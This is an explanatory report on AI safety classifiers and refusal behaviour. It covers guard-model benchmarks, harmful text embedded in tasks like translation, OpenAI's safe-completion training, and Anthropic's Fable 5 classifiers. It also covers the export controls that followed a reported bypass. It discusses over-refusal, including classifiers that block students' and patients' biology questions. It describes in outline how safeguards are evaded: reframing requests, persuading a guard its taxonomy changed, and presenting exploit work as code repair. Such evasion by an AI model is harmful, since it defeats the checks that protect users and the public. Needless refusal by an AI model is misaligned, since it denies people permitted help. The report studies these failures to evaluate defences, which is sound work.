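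Real content falls into several categories far more often. In the safety datasets that Mo and colleagues relabelled, about a third of the unsafe samples had more than one category. In *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026), about a quarter of the 650 harmful videos in one test set have more than one label, compared with 9.4% of the 500 violent videos in another. These are different kinds of material, but the gap from 0.05% is too large to be chance. Llama Guard can list several categories but almost never did, so its labels reflect how it assigns categories more than what the prompts contain.

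The small models differed in how far they copied this habit. The generative one, which writes its output as text like Llama Guard, never named two categories in the test. The models that score each category separately named two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their "unsafe" outputs, because more than one score can exceed its threshold at once. The test had no labels to check those extra categories against, so it is unknown whether they were right.

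Other developers also reduce training data to one category per item. For Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, several language models labelled the training data and the developers kept the most frequent category, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). If three models chose violence and two chose hate, the developers would label the text as violence and lose the evidence that it might be both. The classifier described in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) instead gives 14 independent scores, and its developers adjusted the training for categories that often occur together. They trained it partly on graded scores from a larger model, which can show that a text is mostly violent and somewhat hateful.

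### Weak categories in other guard models

Other guard models also perform unevenly across categories. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also called Poly-Guard, tested 19 guard models against rules from over 150 policy documents. On rules for Instagram, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Llama Guard's average over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in Llama Guard 4, and its misinformation score rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But its hate speech score fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

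In the same study, the models were more likely to miss harm than to raise a false alarm. On social media content, their average precision was 0.701 and their average recall was 0.479. This fits the August finding that missed content is usually labeled "safe".

Under attack, the share of disguised items that got past the five leading guards ranged from 19.8% for WildGuard to 92.8% for a version of IBM's Granite Guardian. The finding that guards resist attack better in severe categories rests on items based on the EU's AI Act. It compares practices that the Act bans outright, such as subliminal manipulation, with less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. The authors suggest that the banned practices are easier to recognise and that developers train their guards harder on them. One attack strategy involved categories, but it tried to convince the guard that the taxonomy had changed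 and left the harmful content in place. Its effect is not broken out from that of the other strategies in the main results.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared newer guards without disguising the prompts. They gave 24 systems 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, along with 300 harmless ones, and left out borderline cases. They recorded whether each system flagged a prompt, not whether it named the right category. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each of three guards flagged, and the average for all 24.

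| Category | Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI moderation | Average of 24 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest conduct ("Integrity & Quality") | 88.0 | 47.0 | 47.2 | 65.7 |
| Hate speech | 85.0 | 42.2 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 93.0 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 74.4 |
| Privacy | 93.0 | 69.0 | 46.2 | 76.1 |
| Self-harm | 91.0 | 64.2 | 87.4 | 77.6 |
| Physical harm | 98.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 90.1 |
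| Harm to minors | 99.0 | 87.2 | 95.0 | 90.6 |
| All 11 categories | 94.9 | 70.4 | 74.1 | |

OpenAI's three weakest categories here are manipulation, privacy and dishonest conduct. None has its own category in OpenAI's taxonomy, as one would expect if harmful content evades moderation where the taxonomy has gaps. Llama Guard 4's weakness on hate speech needs another explanation, because Meta has included hate in its taxonomy since the first version. The prompts may partly explain it, since most of the hate speech prompts in BELLS-O are statements, while the other categories mainly contain requests. Models in the August study also passed hate speech as safe more often than any other category, yet it was one of the better categories in GuardSet-X. A weak result for a category in one test may therefore reflect the choice of examples as much as the guard. With 100 prompts per category, each percentage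 also has a margin of error of up to about ten points.

Deciding whether to block a prompt may not require a taxonomy. Waibl and colleagues gave general language models a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or not, without listing categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b flagged 93.5% of the harmful prompts and 0.3% of the harmless ones. They also tested a longer instruction on four models, with and without their taxonomy. Adding the taxonomy raised accuracy for two models, lowered it for one and left the fourth unchanged.

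Qwen3Guard did best overall in BELLS-O, and its developers checked how well it names categories. They report strong results for all categories except copyright, which is rare. However, they tested only unsafe items, so their results don't measure how often it labels harmful content in each category as safe. Its taxonomy also makes naming categories easier, because a single category, unethical acts, covers hate speech, harassment, defamation and several other harms, so Qwen3Guard doesn't have to tell hate from defamation as Llama Guard does.

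Part of Qwen3Guard's high detection rate comes from counting doubtful cases as harmful. It has a third output, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. To find training examples, the developers trained some models to be stricter and others more lenient, and used the "controversial" label where the two groups disagreed. In strict mode, which treats "controversial" as harmful, Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O. In loose mode, which treats it as safe, it would have flagged 82.3%.

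Strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, but those prompts were all clearly harmless. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, which follows a more permissive policy, switching from loose to strict mode lowered the 8B model's F1 from 0.813 to 0.688. On Aegis, a dataset with a stricter policy, the same change raised its F1 from 0.760 to 0.914.

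## Harmful material placed inside harmless tasks

Guard models check requests and answers from outside the AI model that writes the answers. That model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, but users sometimes get past this training by reframing what they ask for. Reframing shifts a request into a permitted category by making it look like an ordinary task, such as translating a document, or appear to serve a legitimate purpose, such as education, fiction or research.

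A small change in a request's tone can affect whether a model answers it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same pyrotechnics calculations, both made to o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded a little more like a plan.

### True purposes and invented ones

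Some users lie about their purpose, and attackers have passed off cyberattacks as authorised security work. But many people who say they are writing a novel or teaching a class are telling the truth, and a model can rarely check such claims from a single message.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to assume the best when a request is ambiguous, and never to question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get an answer, even though a thief could send the same message. OpenAI admits this is not ideal. It regards the thief's request as misuse by a person, which may lead to action against the account, and does not count the answer as a fault in the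 model.

OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for detailed instructions on dangerous or illicit activities, so a real researcher gets the same limited answer as someone posing as one. This makes lying about a purpose less useful, but it also means real researchers get less help. Admitting to a bad purpose can turn an acceptable request into one the model should refuse. For example, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem, but should refuse once the user says they want to build the bomb.

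A model that refuses everything that might hide a bad purpose will also refuse harmless requests from honest users. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often recent models refuse harmless prompts. The rates were 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, an older test set, and 15.2% to 45.2% on the newer and harder FalseReject. Separate classifiers can also block harmless prompts. On a third set, one blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused only a further 6.2%.

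### Nine models and 1,357 harmful texts

A user can also attach harmful text to an everyday task without stating a purpose. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond.

The researchers wanted harmful text that was not in the models' training data, so they had an uncensored language model write it. They kept 50 of the questions it produced for each of ten categories in OpenAI's moderation taxonomy, and had it answer each question five times. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers, and the flagged answers became the test material. Two people checked 400 of them and agreed, after discussion, that all 400 were harmful.

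The ten categories leave out sexual content involving minors and OpenAI's two categories for advice on wrongdoing. The second omission is more surprising because the paper opens with the example of a user who wants instructions for making weapons translated.

Chu and colleagues combined each text with each of nine tasks that break no rules by themselves. Three of the tasks rework the supplied text, for example by translating it. Three build on it using the model's own knowledge, and three rely mainly on that knowledge. This gave 12,213 requests per model, and OpenAI's moderation model judged the answers.

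Their main score, K-HRN, stands for "harmful response number per knowledge piece". It counts how many of the nine tasks led to a harmful answer for a given text, so it runs from 0 to 9. (The paper's introduction gives the minimum as 1, but several of its averages are lower than that.) The average scores for the nine models were:

| Model | Average K-HRN |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.035 |
| Qwen3 | 3.942 |
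| Vicuna | 3.868 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.195 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.905 |
| Gemma | 1.061 |
| Llama 2 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3 | 0.178 |

With Qwen3, a harmful text led to a harmful answer in about four of the nine tasks. Llama 3's exact score is doubtful because the study also reports the average share of harmful answers per task, which should be one ninth of K-HRN but is about twice that for Llama 3. Llama 3 still has the lowest score on both measures.

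Tasks that rework the supplied text were the riskiest, with harmful answers 41% of the time on average. The figure was 32% for tasks that build on the text and 10% for those that rely mainly on the model's own knowledge. The categories differed at least as much:

| Category | Texts | Average K-HRN | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violence/graphic | 93 | 4.813 | Llama 3 (1.559) | Gemini 3 Pro (7.194) |
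| sexual | 220 | 3.523 | Llama 3 (0.109) | Vicuna (6.418) |
| violence | 108 | 3.353 | Llama 3 (0.148) | GPT-5.2 (7.250) |
| self-harm/intent | 136 | 2.984 | Llama 3 (0.206) | Gemini 3 Pro (5.213) |
| harassment/threatening | 46 | 2.034 | Llama 3 (0.000) | Qwen3 (4.717) |
| self-harm | 219 | 2.021 | Llama 3 (0.064) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (4.530) |
| self-harm/instructions | 225 | 1.988 | Llama 3 (0.013) | Vicuna (4.884) |
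| harassment | 53 | 1.757 | Llama 3 (0.075) | Gemini 3 Pro (3.962) |
| hate/threatening | 163 | 1.365 | Llama 2 (0.025) | Gemini 3 Pro (2.656) |
| hate | 94 | 0.883 | Llama 2 (0.000) | Gemini 3 Pro (1.883) |

### Why violence scores high and hate scores low

Chu and colleagues conclude that developers have aligned their models unevenly across types of harm. Seven of the nine models scored lowest on hate. The highest-scoring category varied more, with graphic violence first for five models, sexual content for three, and ordinary violence for GPT-5.2.

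A text counts as graphic violence if it describes death or injury in detail, and a model could translate such a text even if it reliably refuses to help with violent crimes. This could explain why the scores for violence seem to conflict with other tests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, models did not comply with 95% of requests for help with violent crimes, compared with only 47% of requests for specialised advice.

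The scoring may also give some categories higher scores than others. A summary of a gory text usually still describes injuries, so the moderation model is likely to flag it again. A summary of a hateful text may no longer be hateful if it merely reports what the author believes. Hate would then get a lower K-HRN even if the models processed both kinds of text equally often. Chu and colleagues found that the moderation model agreed with human annotators on about 81% of a sample of 600 answers, but they do not report agreement by category.

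Automated judges of harm have wider problems too. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that an answer is harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for it. They tested nearly 20 existing judges and metrics on ranking harmful answers above harmless ones, and the best scored 0.823 out of 1. K-HRN covers only the first of these conditions, because it measures whether the model produced harmful text and not whether the user gained anything from it.

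OpenAI uses similar reasoning to permit some of these tasks. The Model Spec tells models to comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase or summarise text that the user supplies, even if they should not write such text themselves. The exception covers gore and erotica, but never sexual content involving minors, and the model may not add harmful details. OpenAI argues that transforming the text adds little risk because the user already has it and other tools could do the same. It also points out that content moderators need this kind of help.

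Some of the behaviour that Chu and colleagues count as failure in GPT-5.2 is therefore what OpenAI asked for. A more permissive policy could explain part of why they found GPT-5.2 less safe than GPT-4 Turbo, which came out before the first Model Spec.

Chu and colleagues would hold models to the stricter standard of professional translators, whose international association requires them to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They give the example of an English text on how to bully people, which could do harm in French-speaking communities if a model translated it. OpenAI's argument is weakest in cases like this, because the user already has the text but the new readers do not.

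### Are the models "unwitting accomplices"?

According to Chu and colleagues, models can tell harmful text from harmless text but often fail to check, which makes them "unwitting accomplices". They asked six models to translate the 94 hateful texts, with and without an instruction to check the text first, and had people judge the results. With the instruction, five of the models produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated every text without the instruction and 27.7% of them with it. When a model judged a text harmful, it nearly always refused the task.

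This is good evidence that the models can recognise hateful text. It is weaker evidence of why they don't do so unprompted, because an instruction to check for violations also implies that the model should refuse them. The experiment covered only hate, the category with the lowest risk in the main test, and the paper reports results only for the six older models.

In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) measured separately whether models recognise research misconduct and whether they refuse to help with it. They gave eight models 1,080 requests for help with misconduct, such as fabricating data, in wordings that ranged from blatant to very covert. When asked whether fulfilling the most covert requests would be misconduct, the models answered yes 91% of the time. When given the same requests as ordinary tasks, the models refused only about a third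 and carried out 66% of those they had recognised as misconduct. Results varied widely between models. Across all wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the requests it had recognised as misconduct, and GPT-4o helped with 72.5%.

The 91% overstates how well the models recognise misconduct, since they also labelled about a quarter of the harmless requests as misconduct. Even so, inability to recognise the problem cannot explain most of the failures. Meguimtsop and Acuna caution that a model's judgement in a separate conversation doesn't show whether it notices the misconduct while doing the task. It might never consider the question, or it might notice and help anyway.

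The remedy is similar in either case. Telling the models to assess the request before responding raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58% to 87%, and of harmless requests from 2% to 6%. Reminding the models of the principles of responsible research had a similar effect, with refusal rates of 86% and 4%.

An operator can also use a guard model to check texts, but this works less well on long documents. When Chu and colleagues screened the hateful texts with Llama Guard 3, no harmful translations got through. When the same texts were part of longer, mostly harmless documents, GPT-5.2 produced harmful translations for 75.5% of them. Screening the documents in chunks of at most 300 words reduced this to 3.2%. The rates were lower with OpenAI's moderation model, at 5.3% for whole documents and 1.1% for chunks, but that model had an advantage because it had flagged every one of these texts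 when the researchers built the dataset.

### Safe completions: judging the answer

All of these checks depend on spotting a bad request or document. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI propose training models on the safety of their answers instead. If an answer contains nothing dangerous, it matters much less whether the user lied about the purpose. They call the method safe-completion training, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5.

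In the first of two training stages, the model learns from examples how to apply a written policy and choose one of three responses. It can answer in full if the request is harmless, give only high-level guidance if the subject is restricted, or decline and offer an alternative if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for each. One reward model scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something safer. The reward is the product of the two scores:

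r = h × s.

Suppose someone asks a dual-use question, one with both legitimate and harmful applications. A detailed, dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. A general explanation that points to safer resources, with h = 0.7 and s = 1, earns 0.7, so the model learns to prefer it. If the scores were added instead, the dangerous answer would earn 1.0, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1.

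Multiplication still allows some trade-offs. A perfectly helpful answer with a minor violation, say s = 0.8, would score 0.8, more than the fully compliant explanation. Training could therefore leave mild violations in place while still suppressing severe ones.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to suit the method. The old policy depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would give "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable under this test, but targeted, practical guidance is not. A user who states a plan to do harm should still get a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

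### Results by intent

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and trained two smaller models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. The smaller pair is the fairer test because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

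| Intent of the prompt | Safety, smaller pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, smaller pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | about the same | small gain | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | about the same | gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is explained by the scale, which gives more helpful refusals higher scores. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and one with a suitable alternative can score 3. However, in the smaller pair, safe-completion training made the model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of low severity.

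They also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were, without showing the grader OpenAI's policy. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% and 3.7%, respectively), compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only the unsafe answers, so they do not measure how often either model failed. In the smaller pair, both methods were equally safe on these prompts, and safe completions were about half a point more helpful.

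Human reviewers, who did not see the policy either, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe and 85% of o3's. For the smaller pair of models, the figures were 90% with safe completions and 87% with refusals. These safety differences are modest, but reviewers also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%. Better answers for honest users are therefore as much a part of the case for the method as preventing misuse.

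### How later models have done

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, ran an outside test of the same idea on 20 models. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Because the task stays the same within a set, the test can show whether a model adjusts its help to the user's apparent intent.

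GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, scored highest on the main measure, which multiplies safety by helpfulness, much as the training reward does. It scored 0.56 out of 1, against an average of 0.42. Its average safety was only about as high as that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, but GPT-5.4 was more consistently safe across the three versions of a task. GPT-5.4 also helped write the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, including its own.

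The wording of a request still strongly affects whether the answer is safe. On average, the models answered every paraphrase safely in 53% of the dual-use sets and every paraphrase unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, safety depended on the wording, which is the weakness Yuan and colleagues had set out to fix. GPT-5.4's safe answers were about equally useful across paraphrases, but small changes in wording could turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

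Uppaal and colleagues then showed the models the dual-use prompts they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often recommended a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given unsafe detail the first time. Other models more often approved a full answer. The "unwitting accomplice" explanation therefore fits GPT-5.4 rather poorly and some other models better.

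The most awkward finding for safe completions is that the grader judged 58% of high-level answers unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for answers that simply did what the user asked. When a model first turned the request into a safer task and helped with that instead, the grader judged only 19% of its answers unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues say that general answers can still reveal useful mechanisms and weak points.

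These percentages are averages over 20 models, many of them from developers other than OpenAI. Response styles were also not assigned, so the models may have given high-level answers more often on the riskiest prompts, which would make that style look worse than it is. The grader was less reliable here too, making larger errors on dual-use answers than individual human annotators did. Still, OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches both general answers and redirection to safer alternatives, and the result suggests that redirection is the better choice when a request is ambiguous.

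Other researchers are also moving towards training on the quality of safe answers, but some want to keep firm refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### When a harmless answer contributes to harm

Judging the answer does not catch all misuse, because an answer that looks harmless on its own can still help someone do harm. The thief who poses as a shopkeeper gets an unobjectionable list. A scammer can ask for a polite business email, and a user with a larger plan can ask for one innocuous piece of it at a time. The reward models in safe-completion training score only the prompt and the final answer, so their scores cannot reflect what the user does next.

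Defenders can reply that judging the request works no better. A liar and an honest shopkeeper would send the same request for the shoplifting list, and a model that refused both would fail the shopkeeper. If the model limits what the answer contains, a liar who fools it at least gains less. The biological-risk results support this reply, since GPT-5 Thinking's failures were much less severe than o3's.

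They can also say that "meaningful facilitation" already covers the problem, because a general answer that made a harmful act much easier would break the policy. The policy as written does cover such answers, but the unsafe high-level answers in OpenSafeIntent show that models misjudge which answers break it. Better training could in principle reduce these failures, because the grader could see the harm by reading the answers. Such training could not help with the scammer's email, which contains nothing objectionable.

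For cases like that, OpenAI relies on measures outside the model. It says that spam and scams are difficult to prevent through model behaviour because the violation is in how people later use the text, and that the model often lacks the context to judge misuse. The company can monitor accounts, block particular requests and respond to reports. These measures can draw on more than one conversation, but the model may already have given much of the help by the time a pattern is visible.

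## Claude Fable 5's separate cyber and biology classifiers

A developer can put a separate classifier between the user and the model for subjects where a single bad answer could do great damage. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model after researchers at Amazon got security work past the cybersecurity classifier.

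Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards removed. Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations, such as those that defend critical software. The classifiers are therefore most of the difference between the public product and the restricted one.

### A classifier for each domain

In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three areas with their own classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). The classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. If one flags something, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice.

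Anthropic also restricted some work on developing large language models, at first without showing users when the safeguard was triggered. It apologised within days and made this safeguard visible too. Anthropic explained in the apology (reproduced in Willison, 2026) that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and flag very few harmless requests.

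The arrangement works like the any-category rule, except that a flagged request usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. This makes false positives less disruptive for users. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls these blocked requests the "safety margin" and made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

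At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8. That is an average over all users, most of whom presumably ask nothing about hacking or viruses. People who work in those fields encountered fallbacks more often. Almost every biology question fell back at first, and in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic still warns of high fallback rates for routine cybersecurity work.

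The classifiers did well in testing before the launch. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. These requests are a weaker test of what happens when a request looks like ordinary programming. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

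### Why cybersecurity is a hard boundary

A programmer fixing a security flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to find the flaw and work out how to trigger it. The programmer then changes the code and checks that the flaw is gone, while the attacker builds an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a system do something it shouldn't. Even these later steps overlap, because a good way to check a repair is to try to exploit the flaw again.

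Defenders therefore write exploits too. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare tested an earlier Mythos model on its own live code. The model combined minor bugs and wrote "proof of concept" code to test whether they were exploitable. Mozilla used the same model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

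After the July relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | block for now |
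| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | allow |

Some of these boundaries depend on facts that the request does not contain. A penetration test is an attack that the system's owner has authorised, and Anthropic says it differs from a real attack in who does the work and with what permission. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could find it and high-risk if only Fable 5 could, so the same request can move to a lower-risk category when a competitor releases a better model. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check these facts and has to guess them from the request.

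Fixing a known flaw is benign, but a programmer who asks for a repair without knowing what is wrong is also asking the model to find the flaw, which may be dual use.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Fable 5 refused an open request for security analysis but complied when the Amazon researchers presented the work as code repair. It identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

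On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models* describes this as the first known use of export controls to pull AI software from public access. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

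The two sides disagreed about what the report showed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. In *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns described to Axios a more limited jailbreak that let Fable 5 write proofs of concept.

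Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and gave users nothing new. It tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over findings like this would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

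Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. She rejected the word "bypass". In her view, the researchers had asked for defensive help and received it, and removing that ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. According to Moussouris, the researchers used publicly known flaws and ones they had planted themselves, so it is not surprising that other models could find them too. The technique might also have worked on an obscure flaw that only Fable 5 could find, which would be more worrying, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes a test of that.

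### How far this was a category shift

The bypass resembles a category shift because Fable 5 refused the work under one description and did it under another that looked like a permitted use. But it is a category shift only if the work was still harmful under the second description, which is disputed. If Moussouris is right, the original request was harmless too, and the classifier's first refusal was the mistake.

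Anthropic took a position in between. It called the behaviour a borderline case, meaning a task that its safeguards block out of caution although it is unlikely to be dangerous. The exploit demonstration fits that description less easily, because Anthropic's published list puts developing exploits under high-risk dual use. The list's entry for finding flaws makes an exception for what other models can already do, but its entry for developing exploits does not.

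Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would produce a different result from the list. Its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak that scores zero on this criterion counts as merely informational, whatever category its output belongs to. If eight other models can write the same exploit, the Amazon finding would presumably score at or near zero. The government had no such scale in June, and Anthropic says the industry still has no agreed way to judge when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on.

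### What the new classifier costs

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a retrained cybersecurity classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block variations.

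But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this at the relaunch but did not say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the change was worth making.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 programming requests are disguised attempts to build an exploit. A narrow classifier catches 5 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless requests, or about 50. If the developer widens the category to cover more of the harmless work that resembles exploit building, the classifier might catch 9 but flag 2% of the harmless requests, or about 200. It would then stop four more attackers and interrupt about 150 more harmless requests. That tradeoff could be worthwhile if each attacker could shut down a hospital, but not if all four could get the same help from another model.

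According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This finding is awkward for the government's case because it suggests that the testers did not regard the Amazon technique as a major failure of the original safeguards, and because it comes from the same department that had imposed the export controls.

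Security professionals had mostly opposed the controls. More than 100 of them signed an open letter warning that taking the best tools away from defenders without good reason was dangerous. The return of Fable 5 only partly addressed that concern. Moussouris points out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Before the relaunch, she had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first claim, at least for that one technique, but the extra flags on coding and debugging are consistent with the second.

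### Redrawing the biology category

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic began with a category so wide that it covered nearly the whole subject. When a classifier blocks almost everything in a field, an attacker can't get past it by disguising a harmful request as a permitted one on a related topic. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that people with dangerous aims can make their work look like ordinary research, and that real research often involves dangerous materials. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

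The biology classifier also blocks questions from students and patients. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke, with one observer quipping that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the category. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, describing harmless uses in detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Dual-use requests, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to a less capable model, now Opus 5.

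The 85% drop means that about 850 of every 1,000 biology requests that used to fall back no longer do. If the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests that the old one caught, then Anthropic now considers those 850 safe for Fable 5 to answer, and most of what the old one blocked was ordinary work. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it has not published how often either version misses such requests.

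The two changes moved in opposite directions and worked differently. The cybersecurity update allowed more false positives to close a gap. The biology update seems to have made the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from similar harmless ones, so it can block fewer harmless requests without letting through an equal share of harmful ones. This was probably easier in biology, because a question about a blood test looks different from a question about modifying a virus, while a request to repair code can look the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it.

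Better rules did not help professional biologists, whose work is still restricted. Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. For these users, it is starting to check the person instead of the request. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards, and a similar programme for cybersecurity covers its Opus models. Verification provides some of the missing context about who is asking, but it does not help a student, or a small company that has not applied.

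### The pause on new releases

Cybersecurity requests were still harder to classify accurately than biology requests in autumn 2026. Anthropic charges users for requests that the biology, distillation or model-development classifier blocks before Fable 5 has begun to answer, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for such blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, because the three charged categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, according to its help page. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a programmer can lose access to Fable 5 in the middle of a task because of something in a document.

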